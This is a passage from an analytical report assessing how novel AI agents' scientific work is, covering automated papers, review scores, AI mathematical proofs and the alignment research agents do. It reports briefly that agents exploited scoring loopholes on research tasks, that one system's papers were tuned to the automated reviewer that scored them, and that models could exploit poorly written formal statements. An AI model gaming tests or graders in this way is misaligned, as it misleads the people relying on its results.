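It is just as hard to average away a gap in knowledge that all the reviewers share. In the first study, reviewers spent about half an hour on each proposal, and in 80 of the 298 reviews they linked to earlier papers to explain why an idea wasn't novel, but they missed the 2023 paper that Gupta and Pruthi's experts later matched to one of the proposals. Twenty water engineers could all rate the pump study as highly novel if none of them had read about railway bearings, even though a railway engineer might recognise the idea at once.

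## How new are complete papers written by AI agents?

A finished paper gives evaluators more to judge than a proposal does, because they can see what the agent did. Researchers have sent these papers to peer review, had specialists grade them, and compared them with human papers on similar subjects.

### Sakana's workshop papers

The best-known test involved The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's system, whose novelty check has accepted familiar ideas as new. In 2025, Yamada and colleagues submitted three of its papers to an ICLR workshop on why promising deep learning methods fail in practice. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance, and the other two fell short. The higher-scoring paper reported a negative result, which suited the workshop's theme. Sakana withdrew its papers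 after review, as agreed with the organisers beforehand.

The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference. If three papers each had a 70% chance of acceptance, at most one would get in about 22% of the time, so one acceptance out of three doesn't show whether Sakana's papers were better or worse than typical submissions. Sakana's researchers judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

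People also chose what to submit. The three papers came from 161 ideas, 30 attempts at experiments and 37 write-ups. At each stage, the team checked whether the idea suited the workshop and looked feasible, whether the code ran and tested the idea, and whether the manuscript was in order, but novelty was not one of the criteria.

*Nature* published Yamada and colleagues' account of The AI Scientist in 2026. People wrote that account, so its publication isn't another success for a machine-written paper. They report that the system often generates very similar ideas in different runs, and can write a whole paper without detecting that somebody has already explored the idea. They think it is good at combining known concepts and varying familiar themes, but they have seen no hint that it can produce a paradigm-shifting hypothesis.

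They also describe a success in which The AI Scientist proposed an idea that a human team later pursued independently and published in the journal *Physica D*, with better experiments. This is more direct evidence of a new idea than the workshop result, because the proposal came before the human paper. But a system that generates many ideas will sometimes propose one that researchers later publish, and a single match doesn't show how often that happens.

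The system's own novelty ratings are little help in finding such ideas. In one run, an earlier version proposed comparing three standard ways of setting a neural network's initial weights to see how they affect a known quirk of training, and rated the idea 8 out of 10 for novelty. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) similarly reports that a newer agent, Claude Code, repeatedly presented a cosine learning-rate schedule, a long-established way of adjusting how fast a model learns, as a creative breakthrough.

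Sakana's automated reviewer gives higher scores to papers written with newer models, which suggests that the quality of the papers is improving. But the reviewer scores soundness, presentation and contribution, and doesn't search the literature, so the trend is only weak evidence that the papers are becoming more novel.

### Acceptances without the rejections

Intology's system Zochi passed a harder test when ACL 2025, a leading language-processing conference, accepted one of its papers for the main proceedings. Zochi's share of the work is less clear. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that people helped to prepare the manuscript, review it internally and answer the referees. Yamada and colleagues, whose system competes with Zochi, say that people also steered Zochi's experiments and made figures by hand. If people did steer the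 experiments, they may have contributed some of whatever was new in the paper.

The same problem arises with Carl, a system from Autoscience. Yamada and colleagues say that people wrote the related-work sections of Carl's papers. These sections compare the work with earlier research, so people wrote the part that most requires knowing what is new.

An acceptance is also hard to interpret without knowing how many papers the developer submitted. Kirgis and colleagues point out that generating papers is cheap, so a developer can submit many and announce only the acceptances. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits twenty has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance. The announcement could look the same as one from a developer whose only submission was excellent.

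Peer review is noisy enough that repeated submissions raise the chance of an acceptance. NeurIPS twice had two committees independently review the same submissions, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process.

Acceptance wouldn't measure novelty even if we had a complete record of submissions. Referees also reward clear writing, sound experiments and a good fit with the venue, and a referee with only a few hours for the review may not know the closest earlier work.

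Fujimura avoids selective reporting of the final system's results by including all five of its runs, so readers can see what it produces each time. However, 13 development runs also helped Fujimura choose the research area. AI reviewers who read only the papers judged the five at or near workshop level, but even high ratings for all of them would not show how new they were.

### A conference for AI authors

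The Agents4Science conference took place in October 2025, and its organisers published every submission and review. Bianchi and colleagues report that 253 of the 315 submissions were complete, and that three language models reviewed these for soundness, significance, clarity and originality. Human experts then reviewed the 79 papers with the highest average scores, and the organisers accepted 48.

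Authors reported that AI had done at least 95% of the work at every stage for 23.3% of submissions and 14.9% of accepted papers. So about 12% of the almost fully automated papers were accepted, compared with 19% of all complete submissions. Human involvement may have improved the papers, or more capable teams may have chosen to be more involved.

Bianchi and colleagues conclude that some of the papers were technically correct but seemed uncreative to human reviewers. Several authors had the same complaint about their AI collaborators, and one wrote that the model struggled to go beyond the templates it had been given. In Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents’ ability to do science*, Risa Wechsler, an astrophysicist who reviewed for the conference, said the papers she saw "were neither interesting nor important". But Silvia Terragni, an engineer at Upwork, thinks AI can come up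 with novel ideas. She described her company's problems to ChatGPT and asked for paper ideas, and one of its suggestions became one of the conference's top three papers.

Wechsler was judging importance more than novelty, and a prize doesn't show that nobody had the idea before. The selection process also limits what the conference can show about originality, because no human expert reviewed the 174 complete papers that the language models scored too low. An unusual idea that scored low would have been rejected at that stage. The models also often disagreed. On a scale from 1 to 6, GPT-5's scores averaged 2.30 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's averaged 4.23.

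In *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?*, Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026) ran four AI scientists on the same 15 research proposals and had three language models, instead of human referees, review the resulting 60 papers. The models also reviewed 15 papers from FARS, the commercial system whose developer had published the proposals. The FARS papers averaged between 2.14 and 2.47 out of 5, and the others between 1.00 and 1.87. Originality was one of the four criteria, but all five systems worked from the same proposals, so FARS couldn't have scored higher by choosing more original questions. The gap more likely reflects how well each system developed and presented the proposals.

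### Grading by people who know the question

Kirgis and colleagues wanted a closer reading than peer review provides, so they devised the shadow evaluation. An agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper, and that paper's authors grade the result. Because the paper is unpublished, the agent can't look up the answer or remember it from training. The graders have spent months on the question, so they are more likely than an ordinary referee to know of obscure earlier work.

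The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when new data differ from the data that a model for tables was built to handle. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model credits and a separate computing budget. It handled the engineering almost entirely alone, running hundreds of experiments and fixing problems with rented processors, but the original authors rejected both of the papers it wrote.

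| Criterion | Paper on personas | Paper on tables |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 | 1/6 |
| Grader's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

The graders gave the paper on personas its highest mark for originality, and originality tied for the highest mark on the paper about tables. Their low opinion of the work evidently didn't determine every score.

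But the originality marks may be too high. The graders credited the papers with new datasets and some new methods, but noted that they built mainly on earlier work. The new datasets were small and either artificial or picked by hand, and the graders considered them among the papers' worst flaws. Being the first to use such a dataset is weak evidence of originality, because other researchers would have had little reason to choose it. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper on tables, also wrote that its contribution matched one earlier study and was "a fraction" of another. Kirgis and colleagues write in their summary that both reviews found no novel contribution, which is hard to reconcile with an originality mark of 3 out of 4.

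The agents' early ideas were better than their later ones. The graders found the first hypotheses reasonable and interesting, and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents tested their most ambitious hypotheses first, on small datasets, and dropped them when the results were weak. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no method of the kind it had been looking for could work. David Africa, who graded the paper on personas, said the remaining hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting". A novelty score for the initial list of ideas would therefore have been a poor guide to the novelty of the finished papers.

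More time or money probably wouldn't have helped much, since both agents finished with more than half of their model credits unspent. They went through up to fifteen rounds of automated self-review, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of looking for a better idea.

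Two papers are too few to show how often agents succeed. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the study on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software and saw much the same failures and again no novel contribution, but stronger models have appeared since. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, had already chosen their own way to answer the question, and co-wrote the evaluation. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, which they disclose.

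These biases could have lowered the overall grades, although the self-reviews suggest that the problems were real. Their effect on the originality grades is harder to predict, but scientists tend to rate ideas like their own as less novel. People supplied both questions, so the test can't show whether an agent would have found a new question worth asking.

### One small gap and one large one

*A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 preprint led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall, reports a much larger study that compares agents' work with human papers. Thirty-five laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks. People provided the computers, budgets and topics, and the agents produced 936 studies with code and data. In most of them, the agents trained or examined fairly small open language models. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes two comparisons with human research.

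In the first, two Gemini models rated 202 agent studies and 202 matched human preprints from the same months, without seeing who had written them. On a 10-point scale, the agent studies scored 2.01 points higher for experimental rigour and 2.08 higher for keeping claims in line with the evidence. They scored 0.39 points lower for novelty and 0.30 lower for significance.

The second comparison covers continual learning, the problem of teaching a model new tasks without making it forget old ones. The researchers compared 125 agent studies with 166 human papers accepted at major conferences in 2025 and 2026. They counted how many introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting, and found that 20% of the agent studies did, compared with 90% of the human papers. Most agent studies only diagnosed a problem in a test environment the agents had built. When agents and people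 asked the same question, only people turned the answer into a method or benchmark that other researchers could use.

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reported that the agents introduced "far fewer novel concepts". That fits the count, but the ratings don't show it.

Part of the difference comes from which human papers were used. The first comparison used preprints, which anyone can post even if they contain little that is new, while the second used papers that had passed conference review, where referees expect a new contribution. Accepted papers would probably score higher than human preprints on the same count, but the size of the gap is unknown.

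The two methods also measure different things. A count includes only papers with at least one contribution of a listed kind, while judges rating a paper can give partial credit for a new measurement or an unusual question. If an agent tested the heartbeat program on eleven new makes of pump, a judge might give the study a middling score, but it probably wouldn't be counted.

A large difference in how often papers make a new contribution can also produce a much smaller difference in average ratings. Suppose a judge gives papers with a new contribution 0.56 points more, on average, than papers without one. If 90% of human papers and 20% of agent studies have such a contribution, their average ratings will differ by 0.7 × 0.56, or 0.39 points. The real comparisons used different samples, so this example doesn't explain the exact result, but it shows that the two findings needn't conflict.

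The ratings are also doubtful because the Gemini judges read only the text. The same project tested whether 21 set-ups for text-only judging could distinguish real text from text with its words scrambled, and according to Maier, all of them failed. A gap of 0.39 points from this kind of judge is therefore not a safe measure of how much less novel the agents' work was.

The count is also biased. The researchers found that 76% of the human papers proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method, compared with 11% of the agent studies. But conferences tend to favour positive results, while the agents' community gave negative results equal credit, and only 22.6% of all its studies reported support for their main hypothesis. Some of the gap may therefore reflect what each community rewards. Even so, a fair count would have to include far more new contributions from the agents' studies to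 close a gap of 70 percentage points.

### Known methods on new tasks

*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examines the novelty of the solutions agents build rather than the papers they write. It tested seven frontier models on 36 long research-and-development tasks and examined each model's best of three solutions to each task, 252 in all. The agents improved their results mainly by combining established techniques. Only three solutions (1.2%) counted as novel after manual review. Another 16 exploited loopholes in the scoring, so solutions that departed from standard practice were more often exploits than new ideas.

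All three novel solutions reframed a particular task, and none introduced a new basic technique. They came from GLM-5.2, Kimi-K2.7-Code and LongCat-2.0. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 performed better but produced none, though three cases are too few to show that stronger models are less original. The study may underestimate how often agents try something new, because it kept only the best of three attempts, so an original solution that performed slightly worse than a standard one would have been left out of the 252.

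The tasks also gave agents little reason to be original, because a familiar method that scored well was a good answer. *rTaste* (2026) instead has each agent read a paper, use it as inspiration for novel research, and choose its own question and first experiment. Most of the first experiments built on the paper, and few opened a new direction. For one paper about faster text generation, the four larger models chose the same first experiment, a check of the paper's correctness argument, in all eight conditions tested.

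Among newer models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol went beyond the paper with a non-obvious experiment more often than Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 did, by 48 percentage points. But reviewers recommended a larger follow-up study more often for the Claude models' experiments. A lab that chose a model only for the originality of its experiments could therefore end up with fewer experiments that reviewers thought worth pursuing.

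### Can an AI scientist outscore human papers?

Google researchers report much stronger results with a system that starts from a published paper. In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave their AI scientist 107 papers accepted at leading machine-learning conferences and asked it to improve on each one. The system lists each paper's limitations and generates ideas for overcoming them. A novelty checker scores the ideas, and the system tests them on part of the benchmark, starting with the highest-scoring ones. It develops the ideas that work and removes components to find out which ones matter. Then it writes a paper and responds to simulated reviews by running more experiments.

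ScientistTwo beat the original method on 86 of the 107 problems. The average improvement was 25.2% and the median was 7.7%, so a few very large gains raised the average. Two automated reviewers then scored the AI papers and the human papers the system had started from. ScholarPeer had also guided the system's revisions, while the Stanford Agentic Reviewer had played no part in developing the system. The table gives average scores out of 10. The human averages in the last row weight each conference by its number of papers.

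| Original papers from | Number of papers (human, AI) | ScholarPeer: human | ScholarPeer: AI | Stanford: human | Stanford: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | 5, 4 | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 38, 33 | 6.2 | 7.3 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| ICML 2026 (highlighted papers) | 64, 49 | 6.9 | 7.6 | 6.1 | 5.7 |
| All | 107, 86 | 6.6 | 7.5 | 5.8 | 5.7 |

The AI papers score clearly higher than the human papers only with ScholarPeer, and they had been revised to address ScholarPeer's comments. With the Stanford reviewer, the AI papers score slightly higher for two conferences and lower for the third, which supplied most of the papers. Overall, the human papers score a little higher.

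The choice of reviewer affects how much revision appears to help. On the ICML problems, the first round of revisions raised the average score from 5.2 to 6.9 with ScholarPeer and from 5.6 to 5.8 with the Stanford reviewer, so the extra experiments seem to have made the papers somewhat better. The second round raised the ScholarPeer score again, to 7.6, but the Stanford score fell to 5.7, probably because the system was by then adapting the papers to ScholarPeer's scoring.

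The AI averages also leave out the 21 problems that led to no successful paper. The Stanford reviewer would accept 62 of the 86 AI papers, which is 72% of the papers but only 58% of the problems when those 21 are counted. It would accept about 88% of the human originals.

The Stanford reviewer isn't a dependable standard either. In the shadow evaluations, it recommended accepting early drafts of papers that specialists later rejected. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also warns against relying on it alone. But it rejected every paper that Nam and colleagues gave it from seven earlier AI scientists, including two by Zochi. If one of those was the ACL paper, the reviewer rejected work that a leading conference had accepted.

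However accurate these scores are, none of them measures novelty. Nam and colleagues also had nine experienced human reviewers assess 33 of the AI papers, and on average the reviewers rated them as highly overall as accepted human papers. The reviewers compared the papers' introductions, methods, several aspects of the experiments, and readiness for publication, but the review form had no item for novelty.

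The evidence does support the more limited claim that ScientistTwo can often improve on a good human paper and write up the improvement to a standard that reviewers consider competitive. It is given the paper's problem, its benchmarks and a method to beat. This is useful work, and it costs an average of $3,765 per paper, only slightly more than each agent's model credits in the shadow evaluations. Those agents had to decide for themselves how to answer an open question, which may be why they did so much worse.

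Some of the improvements also go beyond adjusting settings. Nam and colleagues compared ScientistTwo with AutoSOTA, a system that improves existing code, on five ICLR papers. AutoSOTA changed at most a few lines of configuration each time and added no new algorithmic component. ScientistTwo proposed new methods, but its median gain on the four papers where it succeeded was 2.2%, compared with 5.0% for AutoSOTA.

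One of ScientistTwo's methods, DynaSpec-RAG, forecasts a series of measurements by looking up similar series from the past. An earlier human method did this too, but treated each retrieved series as a single block. The new method splits the series into slow trends and faster fluctuations, weights each part separately, and ignores the retrieved data when they don't help. Its average squared error was about 2.5% lower than the human method's. Splitting a signal by frequency and weighting the parts are both familiar techniques, so this looks like a sensible recombination. Nam and colleagues say that future work should move beyond "local algorithmic refinements". The researchers who developed the earlier method are probably best placed to judge how new the combination is, and they could grade it as in a shadow evaluation.

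## Does solving an open problem show that an AI had a new idea?

If a model proves a statement that nobody had proved before, it can't have copied the proof. This is the strongest argument that AI produces new knowledge. It depends only on the proof being correct and the problem having really been open, so it doesn't require a novelty score or a referee's opinion.

Writing a proof in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check, removes most doubts about its correctness. The checker accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions and permitted axioms. People still have to confirm that the theorem as stated in Lean matches the original problem.

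### What the models proved

On 18 October 2026, an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. A Lean version of the proof followed the next day. The conjecture concerns how sharply waves can focus, and it implies that the most extreme focusing is always brief. It also implies two other central conjectures, including the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room a needle needs to turn in every direction.

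杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* that mathematicians had proved local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019 and the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions in 2025. The model's proof covers every dimension, and its key step is a newly constructed auxiliary equation. Memorising every published paper on the subject would therefore not have given the model a complete proof to repeat.

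In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture is that any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously, so that each could be stretched into the other without tearing, also matches it smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference with the function y = x³, which is continuous in both directions although its inverse has an infinite slope at zero. To disprove the conjecture, the model had to construct a space that matches the sphere continuously and rule out every smooth match. The Lean proof establishes that at least one such "exotic" sphere exists. The accompanying papers also argue that there are infinitely many, which the Lean proof doesn't cover.

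OpenAI had already released solutions to hundreds of problems on 6 October. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the company posed about 4,000 open problems to a model and published results on 372, listing 63% as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42%. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

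### Was the problem really open?

Solving a problem listed as open doesn't show that an AI had a new idea if somebody had already solved it. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues these problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers that already contained the answers, and Weil deleted the announcement.

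Finding those papers was useful, but the ideas in them belonged to other people. Treating Bloom's label as a novelty check was a mistake, because the label was based only on the papers he knew.

People checked more carefully in January 2026, when GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system that writes Lean proofs, solved Erdős problem 728. The problem asks whether there are infinitely many whole numbers a, b and n for which a!b! divides n!(a + b − n)!, with a + b larger than n by more than a multiple of log n, and with a and b not too small compared with n. The original wording was unclear, so contributors to the website first had to reconstruct what Erdős meant. They also searched for an earlier proof. Terence Tao, a mathematician who closely follows AI work on these problems, reported that they found none but did find similar results with similar proofs. Nat Sothanaphan, who translated the Lean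 proof into ordinary mathematics, also noted that its strategy resembled earlier work by Erdős and by Carl Pomerance.

The result for problem 728 appears to be new, though most of the method is not. The search could have missed a proof published in an obscure journal or written in different terminology, just as the pump agent missed the railway-bearing experiment.

A famous problem is much less likely to have an overlooked solution. Anyone who had settled the smooth Poincaré conjecture would have had good reason to announce it, and specialists would have heard. Few people may have looked at some of the 372 problems in the October release, so it is less certain that those were still open.

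### The result, the method, the concept and the question

A solution to an open problem can be new in its result, its method, its concepts, or the question it answers. The result is the statement the solution establishes, and the method is the argument for it. A concept is an object or definition that lets people express something they couldn't express before. The question is what someone set out to answer. Showing that a problem was open establishes only that the result is new.

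The disproof of the smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture shows that an AI can solve an open problem using ideas people had already developed. *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (Morrison, 2026) explains that OpenAI's papers contain two proofs, one of which follows a programme Morrison helped to develop as a research mathematician. That proof uses "lasagna modules", which Morrison defined with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich.

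To build a lasagna module, a mathematician places surfaces inside a four-dimensional space and cuts out small balls. The surfaces meet the edges of these balls in knots or links, and each ball gets a label from an existing theory of knots called Khovanov homology. The surfaces and labels together make up a filling. Some fillings count as equivalent, and the module is what remains after treating those as the same. Two spaces that match smoothly must have the same module, so if their modules differ, the spaces don't match smoothly.

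The question, the main concept and the general plan for this proof came from people. Topologists had been asking the question for decades. The model contributed the result and the part of the method that carried out the plan. That part was presumably hard, since the people who invented the tool hadn't managed it.

The other proof, checked in Lean, counts solutions of equations for objects called monopoles. Mathematicians have used monopole equations to study four-dimensional spaces since the 1990s, so this approach also has human precedents. Specialists would have to judge whether this particular count introduces a new concept, because Lean checks whether an argument is valid, not where its ideas came from.

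The table compares this result with four others.

| Result | Where the method came from | Who posed the question |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős problem 728 solved | Similar to earlier work by Erdős and Pomerance | Erdős, with the wording reconstructed by others |
| Erdős unit-distance conjecture disproved | Number theory that nobody had applied to the problem | Erdős |
| Navier–Stokes equations shown to break down | An approach that two mathematicians had developed | Mathematicians, who made it a Millennium Problem |
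| Local smoothing conjecture proved | Includes a new auxiliary equation | Sogge |
| Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture disproved | Lasagna modules in one proof, monopoles in the other | Topologists |

The auxiliary equation is the best candidate here for a new concept. It may or may not be useful on other problems.

People posed all five questions. Erdős, for example, posed the unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI chose a collection of Erdős problems and found the disproof by running a general-purpose model on them.

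An answer can still change what questions other people ask. In October, an OpenAI model disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which is roughly the claim that no method can solve a basic type of logic puzzle much faster than brute force. 张 (2026) notes in *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* that hundreds of papers had assumed the hypothesis, and that disproving it reopens the question of how fast such computations can be. There is no sign, however, that the model raised this question itself.

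### Who had the idea?

Where a method came from can matter a great deal to the people involved. In September 2026, an OpenAI model proved that a fluid's speed can become infinite under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) reported that the work took 88 hours and 10,000 agents.

Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that the proof used an approach called forcing, which Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. The night before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said that he and Levent Alpöge had used the approach on a related set of equations. He alleged that OpenAI had heard about their progress and adopted their method.

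Sebastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, denied this. He said the company's model had solved the related problem independently and by quite different means, and that OpenAI had used none of the pair's prompts, models or proof. But the full Navier–Stokes proof does follow a similar method, and Bubeck said the model produced it over the weekend. By Buckmaster's account, the news had already reached OpenAI by then.

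A Lean check can't settle this dispute, since the proof is equally valid whoever thought of the method. A full record of the model's input would help, but such records are rare. Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI had published the prompts for only ten of the 372 October results. For most of the others, outsiders can't tell whether somebody suggested an approach to the model.

Mathematicians sometimes recognise the ingredients of an AI's solution. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick, which replaces a geometric space with an object from the study of long-run averages. Sauer had used the trick in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended it. The trick and both papers appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that Sauer thought "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions "deeply creative"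 and said he was stunned.

### Is recombination enough?

Sauer's reaction shows why people disagree about what these proofs mean. The trick was his, but he hadn't thought to use it on those two problems.

People who count recombination as real novelty can point out that human research mostly works the same way. Sauer himself cites the saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they reuse. Uzzi found that the papers most likely to become hits add an unusual combination to mostly conventional sources. In 1986, Don Swanson linked research on fish oil and blood viscosity to research on Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, although no publication had directly connected fish oil with the syndrome. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, treats this as a classic case of a new hypothesis that was already implicit in the literature. People consider Swanson's hypothesis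 new even though its parts were already known, so it seems unfair to apply a stricter standard to a machine.

Some combinations are also very hard to find. The unit-distance problem had been open for about 80 years, despite the efforts of many able people, when a model applied tools from algebraic number theory to it. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who understood the "clever new ideas" in the October papers could use them to do all sorts of new things.

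Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, can also take a system beyond human examples. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In the second game, it played a move on the fifth line that players had learned to make only on the third or fourth, and the move helped it win. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing against itself. It rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over centuries, then dropped some in favour of its own, which top players now study and use. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models in mathematics and coding, so imitating human text isn't the models' only source of ideas.

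The other side can accept all of this. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, argues that the greatest advances reorganised existing knowledge under a new framework, often years after the data became available. On this view, special relativity required Einstein to abandon deeply held intuitions about space and time, and rearranging the accepted ideas would not have been enough. AlphaGo found new moves, but it didn't invent a new game or question the goal of winning. Jeannot also thinks that science depends on researchers who pursue questions no committee has endorsed. Nobody planned the discovery of penicillin, for instance.

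King, who is much more optimistic about AI scientists, agrees that building programs that can invent concepts their designers didn't specify is a central unsolved challenge. Researchers have been trying since the 1970s. The study of agents on 36 research-and-development tasks is consistent with King's view, since none of the solutions introduced a new basic technique.

Jeannot's argument is weaker when it appeals to how language models work. He reports the objection that they are "stochastic interpolation machines", which can only recombine their training data. But that description doesn't tell us which combinations they can't produce, and Einstein also built on existing material. Hendrik Lorentz had already published the equations that relate measurements made by moving observers, and Einstein gave them a new meaning. Boden conceded that there is no clear line between exploring a way of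 thinking and transforming it, and relativity can look like either, depending on how closely we examine its sources.

Jeannot wrote in June 2026, before the largest results appeared. Those results make it hard to argue that AI can produce only small improvements. They are weaker evidence that AI can form new concepts, and hardly any evidence that it can come up with new questions, because people supplied the questions.

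### Evidence that could decide it

Jeannot proposes giving an AI all the scientific data available up to 1905 and seeing whether it discovers special relativity. The test is clear in principle but hard to run well. The training text would have to exclude every later book and article, and there may not be enough older text to train a capable model. The experimenter could also give the answer away in the question. Asking the AI to reconcile the laws of motion with the behaviour of light would point it to the conflict that Einstein had to recognise. In a stricter version, the experimenter would ask only what was wrong with physics.

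The Poincaré result suggests a more modern version. Researchers could train a model on text from before Morrison and colleagues introduced lasagna modules and ask it to settle the conjecture. If it invented something equivalent, that would be strong evidence that models can form new concepts. If it succeeded only when given the papers on lasagna modules, it would have failed to supply the concept itself. The model might also take the monopole route, which would provide little evidence about whether it could invent lasagna modules. Training a separate model for each such test would be expensive.

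An easier method is to wait and see which ideas people adopt. If mathematicians start using the auxiliary equation from the local smoothing proof on unrelated problems, it will look like a new tool rather than a trick that works for only one problem. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the unit-distance disproof has already inspired further work. Adoption measures usefulness more than novelty, and a good idea can be ignored for decades, as Mendel's was. But adoption can at least show that a proof contains an idea people can reuse.

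Whether a solution shows that an AI had a new idea depends on people understanding the proof. When AI proved a century-old mathematical hypothesis in November 2026, Brumfiel (2026) asked in *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution* whether anyone would ever understand it. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and says the company has recruited outside experts to organise groups to study them. One of these proofs could contain a new concept that nobody has noticed yet.

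None of these tests measures whether a model can choose good research questions. To show that it can, a model would have to propose its own problems, and specialists who didn't know their source would have to judge some of them worth years of work. Anthropic (2026) has argued that future evaluations should test whether models can work out which problems deserve attention, and not only whether they can solve the ones people give them.

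### What a decisive test avoids

Despite these limits, a checked proof avoids many of the faults that make novelty scores unreliable. Confident wording or a padded reference list can't make Lean accept an invalid proof. The result also doesn't vary with the prompt, unlike the verdicts of language-model judges.

Novelty checks that wrongly reject new ideas also do less harm when a proof can be checked. Several of the checks that Liu and colleagues tested reject many new ideas, but in mathematics a system can try an unusual approach without first having it judged original, because the proof checker will show whether it works.

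Selecting from many attempts also does less harm when Lean checks the results. A model that attempts 4,000 problems and keeps only the proofs Lean accepts won't favour overrated proofs, however many attempts fail. It can still exploit a badly written formal statement, so people have to read the statements.

This test is reliable, but it gives only a yes or no. A long but routine calculation and a brilliant new argument both pass if they settle an open problem. Solving a problem also doesn't show that it was worth solving.

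Experiments can test AI-generated ideas in a similar way in the natural sciences. King describes Adam, a robot scientist that studied yeast genetics. Adam stored its knowledge and competing hypotheses in formal logic, chose experiments that would distinguish between the hypotheses, ran them with laboratory robots, and updated the probability of each hypothesis. King, who led the project, says Adam was the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through its own cycles of hypothesis and experiment.

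A more recent example is Robin, a system of language-model agents from the research organisation FutureHouse. In 2025, it suggested treating dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, by helping cells at the back of the eye clear debris. It then selected candidate drugs and analysed the results of experiments that people carried out. Ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug, increased this clearing in cultured cells. Robin's developers say that nobody had previously proposed the drug for the disease.

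The experiment supports the claim that ripasudil affects the cells. The claim that nobody had thought of the idea rests instead on a literature search, as it did for the Erdős problems. An effect in cultured cells also doesn't show that the drug helps patients. Laboratory results are noisier than proofs and other teams need to repeat them, but they still don't depend on how impressive the hypothesis sounds.

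Many fields have no test this decisive. A social scientist who proposes a new explanation for falling birth rates can't rerun history without the supposed cause, and several explanations may fit the same data. Such fields also rarely have an agreed list of open problems with clear standards for solving them, and deciding what would count as an answer is often part of the research.

Even in the pump study, a test could settle only some questions. An engineer could run the heartbeat program for a year and count how many failures it predicts, which would show whether the method works. The rival proposal, that failures spread through a network like an infection, is harder to judge. Data could show whether neighbouring pumps tend to fail together, but engineers would still have to decide whether it was better to study the network than the single pump.

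## How new is alignment research done by AI agents?

Alignment research is the work of making AI systems behave as the people who build and use them intend. Some of its problems have tests that can score a solution, which makes them a little like open conjectures with a proof checker. For example, public tests measure how often a language model agrees with a user who is wrong. Other problems, such as finding information that a model has learned but leaves out of its answers, have no agreed test.

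An agent can do useful work on the scored problems by improving a known method on a known test. But if a future model fails in a way that nobody has thought to measure, there will be no test to start from. Somebody will have to notice the failure, define it and find a way to study it, which takes new ideas. So when developers report that agents can do alignment research, it matters whether the agents had new ideas or only tuned old ones.

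### Learning from a weaker teacher

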